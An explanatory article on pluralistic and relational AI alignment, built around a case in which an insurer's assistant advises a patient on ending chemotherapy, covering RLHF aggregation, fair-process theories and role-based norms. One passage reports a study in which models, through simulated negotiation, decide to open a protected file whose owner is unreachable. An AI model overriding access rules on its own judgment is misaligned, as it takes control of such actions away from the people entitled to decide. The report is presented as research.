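# Participatory, Relational and Pluralistic Views of AI Alignment

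## What it means to align AI with many stakeholders

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act according to the values or interests of the people it should serve. Much alignment research concerns one system that pursues one objective. Other researchers start with systems that serve many people who want different things, and ask how those people can decide what the system should do and revise that decision later.

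A public health insurer pays for an assistant built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions), which patients use at home and clinicians use on the ward. A woman with advanced cancer asks it whether she should stop chemotherapy. The patients' association wants the assistant to describe what each course would mean for her remaining months and leave the choice to her. Her oncologists want it to offer no opinion and refer her to her next appointment, because they have her scans and the assistant does not. The insurer wants it to explain that another round of chemotherapy seldom prolongs life at her stage, and to recommend hospice care. Each answer could be truthful, kind and medically defensible, so an engineer told to "align" the assistant still does not know which one it should give.

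In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy whose growth hormone peaked at 8, below the American cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 that many other countries use. They gave it the same facts three times and told it to answer as the physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. According to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, the model recommended hormone treatment when it answered as an endocrinologist and made a scientifically grounded case for refusing it when it answered as an insurer. This is one patient and one model, so it shows that such reversals happen, but not how often.

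Clinicians also disagree among themselves. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians and 12 language models 50 dilemmas, each requiring a choice between two medically reasonable recommendations. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation was chosen by more than 70% of the physicians. The models answered each case ten times, and the median model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. How much a model's answers varied on a case had practically no correlation with how divided the physicians were. However, each physician answered only once and may be just as consistent as a model, and the models did differ from one another in the values they favoured. Chandak and colleagues warn about the effect of scale: a patient can ask a second doctor, but an insurer that installs one model gives everybody the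 same leanings.

### Stakeholders, principals and constitutions

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests an AI system affects, whether or not they use it or have a say in it. The health assistant's stakeholders include the woman, her oncologists, the insurer, the husband who would nurse her at home, and a stranger whose operation the insurer could fund with the money it saves.

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf the system should act, so a system has far fewer principals than stakeholders. The term comes from law and economics. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the American legal definition, under which both sides consent that the agent will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". He applies the framework to AI because AI agents raise familiar problems: the agent has information the principal lacks, it has discretion over how to do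 the job, and its loyalty may be in doubt. Loyalty is hard to define even for an assistant with one principal. If an insurer and a patient both give it instructions, somebody has to decide in advance whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

Developers now write some of those decisions down in model constitutions, which are sets of principles used to train or guide a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the intended values and behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's language model. It lists as principals Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Anthropic's models, and the end users. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh.

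If the health assistant ran on such a model, the insurer would be the operator and the user would be whoever was typing. When the oncologist types, the woman whose treatment is in question is not a principal, so she cannot instruct the model herself. She still has some protection, because Askell and colleagues also tell the model to weigh people's autonomy and wellbeing, but that protection depends on what the developer wrote and how the model applies it.

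### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Along with a constitution, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) influences a model's behaviour. It trains the model towards answers that people prefer when they compare them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts with a model already trained on large amounts of text and on sample answers written by people.

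1. **Comparisons.** Annotators, people whom the developer hires to judge answers, see a question with two answers and mark the better one. Most people find this easier than writing an ideal answer themselves. The group can be small: Yu and colleagues note that about 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.
2. **Reward model.** A second model learns to give every answer a single number, the reward *r*, that predicts how much people would like it. The usual formula for the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal rewards mean a coin toss, and a gap of 0.85 means that A wins about 70% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
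3. **Training.** The developer then adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. A number τ sets how heavy the penalty is.

The formula in the second step introduces the assumption of one scale. As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism, so who supplied a judgment makes no difference.

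Suppose 70% of the annotators firmly prefer the answer that leaves the choice to the woman, and 30% just as firmly prefer the insurer's. The reward model learns a gap of 0.85 between the rewards for the two answers. It would learn the same gap from a group in which every annotator is torn and would pick the first answer seven times out of ten. The rewards therefore do not distinguish conflict between annotators from doubt within each of them.

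The third step can make matters worse for the minority. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the exact solution to the training problem sets the odds between them at (7/3) to the power 1/τ. When τ is 1, the odds are 7 to 3, which happens to match the split among annotators. When τ is 0.1, they are roughly 4,800 to 1, so the view held by nearly a third of the annotators almost never appears in the assistant's answers. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

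Many questions hardly need more than one scale of preference, such as Liu and colleagues' running example of who is president of South Africa, where one model's answer names a former president. Words like "helpful" are harder to judge on a single scale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and that a single number discards the information that people disagreed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score depends on whom the developer sampled and how the training combined their choices.

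Statisticians have relaxed the assumption in several ways. One adds a number for each annotator's reliability, but still assumes a shared scale that some annotators read more accurately than others. Under that model, annotators who side with the insurer look unreliable, though they may be good judges with different priorities. Another approach learns separate rewards for different people or groups. This preserves the disagreement, but the developer must still decide which reward to train on.

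### One principal or several

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand over a task to one or more systems. They classify situations by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, always giving the number of humans first. A "human stakeholder" here is a party that delegates, which makes it a principal in the sense above.

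| Kind of delegation | Principals | AI systems | A version of the health case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One | One | A patient pays for a private assistant of her own |
| Single/multi | One | Several | The insurer runs separate systems for advice, triage and claims |
| Multi/single | Several | One | Patients, clinicians and the insurer share one assistant |
| Multi/multi | Several | Several | The patient's, the hospital's and the insurer's assistants deal with each other |

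An institution can count as one principal if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it like one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets this condition. An insurer probably doesn't meet it if its medical board and finance department want different answers about chemotherapy.

In 2020, most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI dealt with the single/single case, in which one person delegates to one system. Critch and Krueger argue that this case will not stay so simple, in reply to the natural defence that researchers should first learn to make a system do what even one person wants. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the system's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and competitors will have reason to build their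 own systems. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. The part about competitors has held up well, at least for ordinary commercial systems. Kolt records that within a few months of each other in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all presented AI agents that can operate software for a user.

The need for technical preparation for this is less clear. An optimist can expect coordination through laws and treaties, like the 1987 agreement to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries reached 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms threw the stock market into sudden turmoil. Critch and Krueger do not claim to know which example is the better guide. They recommend preparing for the multi/multi case as a precaution, which they acknowledge is a value judgment.

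They also suggest that when many parties are involved, "misaligned" may be easier to agree on than "aligned." People disagree a great deal about what an AI system aligned with all of humanity would be like, but almost everyone agrees that a world in which humans cannot survive would be bad, and there may be many other outcomes that nearly everyone would rank below the status quo. In the hospital example, the patients' association, the oncologists and the insurer would all reject an assistant that invents survival figures or pressures a frightened woman into a decision. They could quickly write down those prohibitions, but they would still have three acceptable answers and no way to choose among them. Using the status quo as the baseline also favors some parties, such as an insurer that already refuses to pay for the treatment.

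### Multi-stakeholder, pluralistic, participatory, relational

People who write about these problems use four adjectives that overlap in practice. The *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* at ICML, a large machine learning conference, lists "multi-stakeholder optimization" among the techniques of pluralistic alignment. The health assistant can still have any one of the four properties and lack another.

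The term *multi-stakeholder* describes whose interests the designers take into account. *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders* (2025), a review that covers clinicians, patients, educators and payers, is multi-stakeholder in this sense. The insurer's engineers could build a multi-stakeholder assistant without consulting patients or clinicians, by assigning weights to cost, patients' comfort and clinicians' time and computing the best compromise. Every patient would get that compromise without having helped choose the weights.

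Pluralistic alignment preserves differences among people's values instead of averaging them. A pluralistic assistant might tell the woman that some people in her position fight for every week while others put comfort first, and explain what follows from each choice. This is one of three forms of pluralism that researchers distinguish. The engineers could write such an answer from published surveys, again without asking anybody. They could also include only differences among patients and ignore the clinicians and the insurer, which would make the assistant pluralistic but hardly multi-stakeholder.

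In a *participatory* approach, affected people help decide how the system should behave. For example, patients, nurses and insurance staff might meet for three weekends and vote that the assistant must never comment on ending treatment. This process is participatory, but it produces one rule for everyone that doesn't reflect the view of the patients who wanted to discuss ending treatment with the assistant.

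Unlike the other three, the *relational* account is a view about what alignment is. It holds that alignment lies in the relationships among people and AI systems, so an engineer cannot add it to the assistant as a feature. Someone who takes this view would ask whether the woman still talks to her oncologist, whether she can object to what the assistant told her, and whether anything changes when she does. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, which uses GPT-4 to imitate different styles of doctor-patient communication, raises the concern that a system that disregards a patient's values could bring back medical paternalism. Paternalism could return even under a rule that patients had voted for, if doctors stopped asking their patients what they want because the assistant now handles the subject.

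Disclosing an AI tool's values is also different from letting people change them. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports a proposal, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard, to label medical AI tools by the priorities built into them, such as saving costs or treating aggressively. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes labels that would separate values about allocating resources from values about the individual patient's care. A label like that on the health assistant would let the woman know that it leans towards the insurer, but would not let her change that.

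### Field models

Some researchers study how values are distributed across a whole population of agents. A field model describes this pattern of values, or of relations, across all agents rather than one agent's objective. In the health case, it would cover thousands of patients, clinicians and assistants that influence one another, and might be used to study whether advice on ending treatment drifts towards the insurer's preference over ten years even though nobody deliberately changed any single assistant. The term "field model" has no settled use, and related work goes by other names. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, writes of "interactive" or "ecosystem" alignment and asks whether alignment can survive as a property of a group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) treats alignment as collective behaviour and applies tools from statistical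 physics. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses the term "market alignment" for a condition that a large enough set of AI agents can meet together even though each is imperfectly aligned.

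## The case for a fair process over a single moral standard

Gabriel (2020), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that engineers need a fair way to choose principles, which is a different task from finding the moral truth. On this view, the insurer, the oncologists and the patients' association should not settle their dispute by asking a moral philosopher what advice to give on ending chemotherapy and having the engineers build her answer into the assistant, even if one moral theory is true and she applies it correctly.

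### Gabriel's argument from disagreement

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People hold conflicting beliefs about value, and many of those beliefs are reasonable. The political philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism.
2. Evidence and argument will not end the disagreement, so even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everybody else of it.
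3. Anyone who built that theory into a powerful AI system would therefore impose it on people who reject it.
4. People are free and equal, and nobody may simply impose their values on others.
5. So developers should look for a fair way to choose principles, one that people can accept while keeping their different moral views.

The case for a fair process rests mostly on the claim that people are free and equal. Failing to convince people does not by itself make it wrong to act. A water company that cannot persuade every customer that chlorine is safe still chlorinates the water. Gabriel's argument works only if questions of value are different because people are entitled to a say in the principles they live under. He also doubts that anyone has found the true moral theory, since every leading Western theory either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known case or leaves too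 much open. His argument does not depend on this doubt, so progress in moral philosophy would not refute it.

Gabriel considers several ways to find fair principles, including looking for an "overlapping consensus", Rawls's term for principles that people share for different reasons. His main candidate is human rights, which some people support because they hold life sacred and others because rights have a fairly good record of protecting people. Rights against violence have wide support but give no guidance on most decisions. A right to health care would give more guidance in the cancer patient's case, but such rights have much less support.

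Gabriel cites a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. The insurer and the patients' association, for example, could both endorse "fairness" and still disagree about hospice. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature.

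Gabriel also uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the woman with cancer, her oncologist or a stranger waiting for an operation has no reason to choose rules that favour any of them. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to choose safe systems and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to want human control and priority for the worst-off. Even with their bias removed, they would still have to decide how much a month of life is worth.

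Voting and public discussion would show that people had actively endorsed a principle. Gabriel thinks AI systems that make decisions on a national scale may need this endorsement to be legitimate, so that even those who lose have reason to accept the result. But no rule for combining people's rankings meets every mild condition we would want, and somebody has to decide who votes.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

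In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that two popular targets for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete because neither gives a system enough guidance once it serves several parties in different domains. For example, all three answers about chemotherapy are honest, and each is helpful to somebody. They also think the usual justification for these targets is the wrong kind, because it does not take seriously the need to justify how the system operates. They conclude that the right target is the principles that fair processes produce, and that these principles can vary with context.

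They add that their account identifies neglected ways a system can stop being aligned. Presumably an assistant could stop being aligned while still giving the same answers, if the insurer removed the patients from the committee that was supposed to review its rules.

Fair treatment is harder to define when some claims are stronger than others. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that takes up Gabriel's 2020 argument, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The woman's claim to decide how she spends her last months looks stronger than a premium payer's claim to save a few cents, so giving each of them one vote could be unfair to her. Someone must then measure each claim's strength, and the parties will disagree about that too. The talk also argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. On Broome's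 view, a lottery can be fair when two people have equal claims to one kidney, because it gives each of them a chance. A patient seems less likely to accept an assistant that decides at random whether to mention hospice.

### From preferences to social roles

Many alignment researchers would say that treating people fairly just means giving weight to what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the "preferentist" approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It draws on rational choice theory, which models people as maximising a single quantity called utility. In a common version, the chance that someone makes choice *c* is proportional to e^(βU(c)), where U(c) is the expected utility of that choice and β measures how reliably they pick what is best by their own standards. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to choosing perfectly.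 Reward models use this rule, with two options and β set to 1, to predict annotators' choices.

Suppose a system sees that the woman usually accepts chemotherapy and infers that she values a longer life. If the signs of β and every utility are reversed, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities for a woman who wants a shorter life and tends to choose what she values least. Observing more of her choices cannot show which description is correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not solve the problem either. Anyone would reject the second description, but doing so requires assumptions about human beings that her choices do not supply.

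Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values may have no common scale. Preferences also change over time and between settings, so a system with a broad job has no stable set of preferences to match, even for one person. When a system serves many people, what one of them wants, all things considered, can differ from the rule she thinks the system should follow. A nurse may want everything possible done for her own mother and still judge that a public insurer's assistant should mention hospice to patients like her mother. A survey of preferences could record only her wish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that all the relevant stakeholders should negotiate those standards.

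Gabriel also gives moral reasons for distrusting preferences. People sometimes prefer what harms them, some want to see others fail, and people who have had little learn to expect little. For example, a patient whose insurer has always refused her may not ask for much.

Thinking in terms of roles settles part of the health case. An assistant that processes claims may weigh costs because claims officers do, but one that advises patients at the bedside should not, for the same reason a nurse should not. The insurer could run both under different standards. *From Talk to Triage* similarly argues for fitting alignment to the domain, task and user, with medical triage among its examples.

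However, a role can carry old injustices. People long expected a good doctor to decide for the patient, for example. The negotiation must therefore be able to change roles, and the outcome then depends on whether the negotiation is fair. Preferences also become relevant again, because each party brings its own to the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they do not aim to give a decisive argument for any one thesis. Their strongest point is that preferences cannot be the whole target of alignment. Preferences can still be evidence of what people value.

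### Whether rational people would agree

The proposals above assume that disagreement will last. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) instead looks for the agreement people might reach if they were wiser and better informed. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky counts what Fred would choose if he knew the facts as part of Fred's "volition".

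The argument then extends from Fred to everyone. Helping people means doing what they would want if they weren't mistaken, and the programmers of a powerful AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else. So the AI should predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, had more time to think and were closer to the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky describes three things that weaken a prediction of what people would wish for: "spread" (unpredictability), "muddle" (self-contradiction), and "distance" (how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today). A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might therefore cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Yudkowsky began to doubt these weighting rules before he finished the essay, because they might make it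 too hard to replace the programmers' first design.

Joel Leibo and co-authors reject the assumption that rational people would converge. They do so in a 2024 theory of appropriateness and in a 2025 paper built around the image of a many-colored quilt. The assumption is hard to test because nobody today has the knowledge or the time that Yudkowsky imagines, so today's disagreements don't refute it and no survey could confirm it. In the cancer patient's case, full knowledge would end any dispute about whether another round of chemotherapy would lengthen her life. But the oncologists and the insurer could still disagree about how many weeks of her life would justify cancelling a stranger's operation, and it isn't clear what further fact would settle that.

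Yudkowsky himself thinks it quite unlikely that everyone would converge on a single grand moral theory. He wants the AI to leave options open where people's predicted wishes diverge, and he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely if those wishes are too chaotic to predict. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. Critch and Krueger similarly observe that people may agree more easily on what is misaligned than on what is aligned. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much agreement would be left for an AI to act on.

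The more practical difference is whose agreement counts. Gabriel wants principles that people can endorse as they are, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would act on the wishes of people who do not exist. If the woman objects to what the AI does in her name, her objection may count for less than the AI's prediction of what she would want. Yudkowsky sees this danger when one human overrides another in this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks Fred's answer should stand, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere. He holds that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but an insurer's chatbot is hardly what he had in mind. By the rule he sets for humans, the chatbot should do only what the patient would readily agree to.

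### Approximating an agreement at limited cost

An assistant with a few seconds to reply cannot convene a fair negotiation or predict humanity's wisest wishes. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from contractualism, the view that moral rules come from agreements people would make under suitable conditions. They define a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties join freely because each expects to do better than with their best alternative. Since the ideal agreement usually takes too much time, data and computation to work out, they conclude that an AI system should approximate it with less demanding methods, and use more resources when the case requires it. The methods range from real bargaining, as in a citizens' assembly, through simulated bargaining to stored rules.

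They measure mutual benefit with the Nash product, which multiplies each party's gain over having no agreement. Suppose a stored rule would give the patient a gain of 6 and the insurer a gain of 2, while a simulated negotiation would find an arrangement worth 4 to each. The sums are equal, but the products are 12 and 16, so the even split is better. The system then subtracts a penalty for the resources each method uses. If the penalty is 1 for the rule and 6 for the simulation, the rule scores 11 and the simulation 10, so the system applies the rule without negotiating.

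That result depends on the units chosen for utility, which are arbitrary. If one doubles all the insurer's numbers, the even split still has the higher product, now by 32 to 24. But the costs stay the same, so after subtracting them the simulation scores higher, by 26 to 23. How hard the system works to find a fair answer therefore depends on a choice of units that nobody has bargained over. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their proposal precise.

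They tested the idea by prompting four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it is out of reach. In the easy half, the usual rule and a negotiation lead to the same answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule benefits everyone. When told to follow rules, the models wrote little and did well only on the easy cases. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both halves but wrote the most. When told to choose between the methods based on the stakes and how unusual the case was, their results fell in between, and this prompt seemed to help the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the most.

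Levine and colleagues wrote both the cases and the correct answers, and they defined the correct answer to a hard case as the one a simulated negotiation can reach. The high scores show that the models can reason this way when told to, but not that the owner of a file would have agreed, since no owner took part.

Bargaining also favours whoever can more easily walk away, and a dying woman cannot easily walk away from her insurer. Suppose the patient and the insurer are dividing 10 units of benefit. If neither would get anything without a deal, the Nash product is highest when each takes 5. If the insurer would have 4 anyway, the product is highest when it takes 7 and leaves the patient 3. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation, which could make the result depend less on bargaining strength.

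### A fair process can endorse a wrong

Gabriel accepts that a committee could follow every rule of fairness and still approve something terrible. People in the past tolerated serious injustices, and people today may be making similar mistakes, so he thinks it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to present morality. One reply is to add requirements about outcomes. In an essay on justice for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel holds that AI systems in certain settings must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. These requirements give the people affected more protection, but anyone who adds them concedes that a fair process is not enough.

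Yudkowsky thinks there is a real possibility that 80% of humanity, even after their wishes are extrapolated, would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yet he refuses to write a list of inalienable rights into the starting design, because that would impose his own views on everyone and he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. Instead, he considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it.

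Someone who believes in moral truth can raise a stronger objection. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine arguments that question whether human values are reliable, given their evolutionary origins. If people favour their relatives over strangers because doing so helped their ancestors to reproduce, their agreement that this is right is weak evidence that it is, however fairly they reached it. Yudkowsky's proposal has the same weakness, since its predictions start from the same human minds. But anyone who offers the engineers better values than the agreed ones still has to explain why people who reject those better values should live under them.

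### Choosing the process and limiting toleration

Fairness is itself a moral standard. Yudkowsky writes of his own proposal that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Someone who believes that priests should decide for everyone else will reject Gabriel's premise that people are free and equal. Even for those who accept it, a vote and a veil of ignorance may lead to different rules for the health assistant. Voting on which method to use would only raise the question again, and Gabriel acknowledges this threat of regress.

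A defender of a fair process can answer that accepting a process requires much less agreement than accepting a whole moral theory. A Catholic hospital and a secular patients' group may never agree about the end of life, but each may accept that the other deserves a hearing. Yudkowsky proposes letting the first procedure rewrite itself, so that its designers' mistakes need not last. He admits, though, that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own criterion. Both answers still require a moral choice at the start, though a smaller or more reversible one.

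A fair process must also rule out some outcomes. In some communities, families expect doctors to tell them about a terminal diagnosis and keep it from the patient. An assistant that followed local custom would keep the secret, while one that put the patient's autonomy first would not. Gabriel argues that local support is not decisive, because governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there. He adds that oppressive or harmful practices may call for built-in limits. Levine and colleagues also want limits on individual users, so that nobody can direct an AI agent to cause others severe or permanent harm.

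It is hard to say whether keeping the diagnosis secret is a harm that these limits should forbid or reflects a reasonable view that a pluralist should respect. Whoever decides what counts as "reasonable" has a good deal of power over the result. Keeping the limits close to rights that most traditions already support would reduce that power, but it would not settle whether the diagnosis may be kept secret.

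### Those who cannot bargain

Infants, animals and people not yet born cannot offer terms or walk away from a deal. A developer could add them to the Nash product, and any arrangement that gave one of them no gain would then score zero. This would protect them strongly, but the developer would have to decide whom to add and what counts as a gain for them, and anyone left out would have no protection.

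Gabriel observes that an AI aligned with living people's preferences would give future people some weight if the living care about them, but that the living are likely to care less about people further in the future. He would rather base the protection of future people on the claim that they matter in themselves. A veil of ignorance could help if it also hid which generation people belong to.

Yudkowsky would begin with humans alive today and let the outcome determine whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He does not want to serve an infant's own wishes alone, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should grow into an adult. Other people's predicted wishes would therefore help determine what happens to the child, much as a guardian's wishes do in a hospital. Guardians can be mistaken or self-interested, as can an insurer that claims to speak for future premium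 payers, and the people they speak for cannot dismiss them. Care ethics and the African tradition of Ubuntu begin with relationships, so the weaker party does not need anything to bargain with.

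## Accounts that locate alignment in relationships

On a relational account, an assistant that gives two people the same answer can be better aligned in one case than in the other. Suppose two women with advanced cancer ask their insurer's assistant whether to stop chemotherapy, and both get the same answer, word for word. One takes it to her oncologist and disputes a sentence about survival, and the insurer tells her it has corrected the text. The other has stopped phoning the ward because the assistant is easier to reach, and nobody replies when she complains. A relational account judges the assistant better aligned in the first case, although an engineer who checks its answers against its objective will find no difference between the two.

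People who take this view make three claims. The first is that people form their values in relationships, so a developer who questions isolated individuals will miss part of what matters. The second is that an assistant's duties depend on the role it fills. The third is that people and AI systems keep changing each other, so both have to keep adjusting. A developer can accept one claim without the others. She might agree that a tutor and a nurse have different duties but still think the rules for each role won't need revising.

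### Values formed in relationships

Ubuntu is a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, summed up by the common saying "a person is a person through other people." Sabelo Mhlambi applied it to AI governance in 2020. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains that Mhlambi wants to base personhood on people's efforts to relate to others instead of on their rationality. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi argues that the harms of AI, and of automated decisions in particular, are in essence violations of this relational personhood.

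Suppose the insurer's software denies coverage for a night nurse, and the woman's husband gives up his job to sit with her. An ordinary audit would check whether the software classified her correctly and whether she had consented to the use of her data. It would at most record the strain on the marriage and the husband's isolation as side effects, but someone who follows Mhlambi would presumably count them as part of the wrong.

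Relational accounts complicate consent. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) contrasts Ubuntu with the dominant model of data governance, which treats privacy as a personal right and consent as a transaction. If a woman gives an insurer her genetic test results, she also reveals something about her daughter's risk of cancer, even though her daughter hasn't consented.

Abeba Birhane makes a related argument about bias in *Algorithmic Injustice: A Relational Ethics Approach* (2021). According to the summary in *Five views on the foundations of data science*, she holds that people who set out to "fix" bias assume there is one correct pattern to find. She argues that even the choice not to look for bias reflects values, and that thinking relationally means seeking out other people's views and knowledge. Suppose the assistant mentions hospice more often to poor patients than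 to rich ones. Engineers could quickly equalise the rates, but if they asked patients and nurses first, they might learn that poor patients reach an oncologist later because the clinics near them have closed. Equalising the rates would leave the clinics closed and make the problem harder to see.

It is hard to dispute that people form values in relationships, but developers still have to decide which relationships to trust. A patient's values may come partly from a family that hides her diagnosis and partly from an insurer that taught her to ask for little. Mhlambi's standard is broader than loyalty to a group. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), he connects Ubuntu with equity and empowerment and asks developers to focus on the dignity of everyone the AI affects. He also accepts that seeking fairness and consensus will always be slow. An insurer can take its time setting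 a general rule on hospice advice, but the patient needs an answer before her next round of treatment.

### Obligations that depend on a role

A user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) uses this exchange to show that whether a reply is appropriate can depend on the chatbot's role. The reply would look like a fault in a wellness app that screens people for mental health problems, but it might seem reasonable from a maths tutor, even if it left the user frustrated or embarrassed.

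They explain the difference with a model of human relationships with four functions. Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything in return. Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping track of them. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers sexual and romantic bonds. Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and discourages others, to varying degrees. Parents owe a young child care and have authority over the child, while close friends owe each other care and usually avoid keeping track of favors.

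Extending the comparison to a carer and a companion gives roughly the following judgments.

| Role | What people expect of a human in that role | Refusing to discuss the user's loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Authority over the lesson and a limited amount of care | Defensible, if the tutor also points to help |
| Carer | Care, with some authority to protect the person | A failure, because noticing distress is part of the job |
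| Companion | Care between equals, with no accounts kept | A failure, and probably a hurtful one, because the user came to be heard |

The right reply also differs by role. A carer could ask how the user has been sleeping and alert a nurse, which would be intrusive from a tutor. A companion could keep the conversation going, but it should not promise to always be there, because the company that runs it may shut it down.

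Some evidence from studying people supports the model. In a US sample, the norms people attached to different relationships predicted their moral judgments of behaviour better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. Earp and colleagues treat whether these norms carry over unchanged to AI as an open question. They also stress that the model describes people's norms and does not show that those norms are right.

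Most AI relationships also involve the company that provides the system. Earp and colleagues compare this to parents who pay a nanny to look after their child. If the parents had to dismiss the nanny, they would try to prepare the child, because they care about the child's welfare for its own sake. A provider has no such built-in concern for its users. When an update to Replika, a companion app, stopped its chatbots from reciprocating sexual advances, some users reported harm. The insurer has similar power over the health assistant. It could tell the assistant to start favouring cheaper treatments without changing the name or friendly tone the woman is used to.

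Earp and colleagues suggest that regulators could require providers to state publicly which role a system is meant to fill, and that regular surveys could check whether users see it that way. This would add detail to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which often classifies systems by field of use. A tutor for small children and a course for adults both count as education, but a child might become emotionally dependent on the tutor, while the adults may mainly need transparency and fair access. General-purpose assistants fit this scheme less well, since one conversation can move from a tax return to a divorce. Earp and colleagues warn that combining roles can leave users unsure which norms apply.

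### Adjustment on both sides

Even a well-chosen role may not suit the same user a year later. Hua Shen and co-authors call alignment "bidirectional" because developers adapt AI systems to people and people adapt to the systems, for example by learning when to rely on them. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, 85 of which they analysed in full. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. The process must put abstract values into practice in different settings, allow for the cognitive limits of both people and machines, and balance the conflicting demands of different groups.

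One person coded all the papers, the search ended in November 2023, and the full analysis favoured papers about implementation over those about governance. The definition therefore summarises how computer scientists had been writing about alignment. It is not evidence that repeated adjustment makes systems behave better.

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) give a reason why the adjustment may never be finished. A long relationship with an AI system can influence both what people say they want and how they judge whether the system delivers it, although engineers usually assume that the system influences neither. Socioaffective alignment is the paper's term for aligning a system with a person's goals while taking account of how the person and the system influence each other socially and emotionally.

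They expect this influence to grow as assistants become more personal and do more on a user's behalf. An assistant that remembers years of conversations is harder to replace, and a user who lets it manage her appointments and correspondence has more to lose by leaving.

### Satisfying preferences that the assistant has shaped

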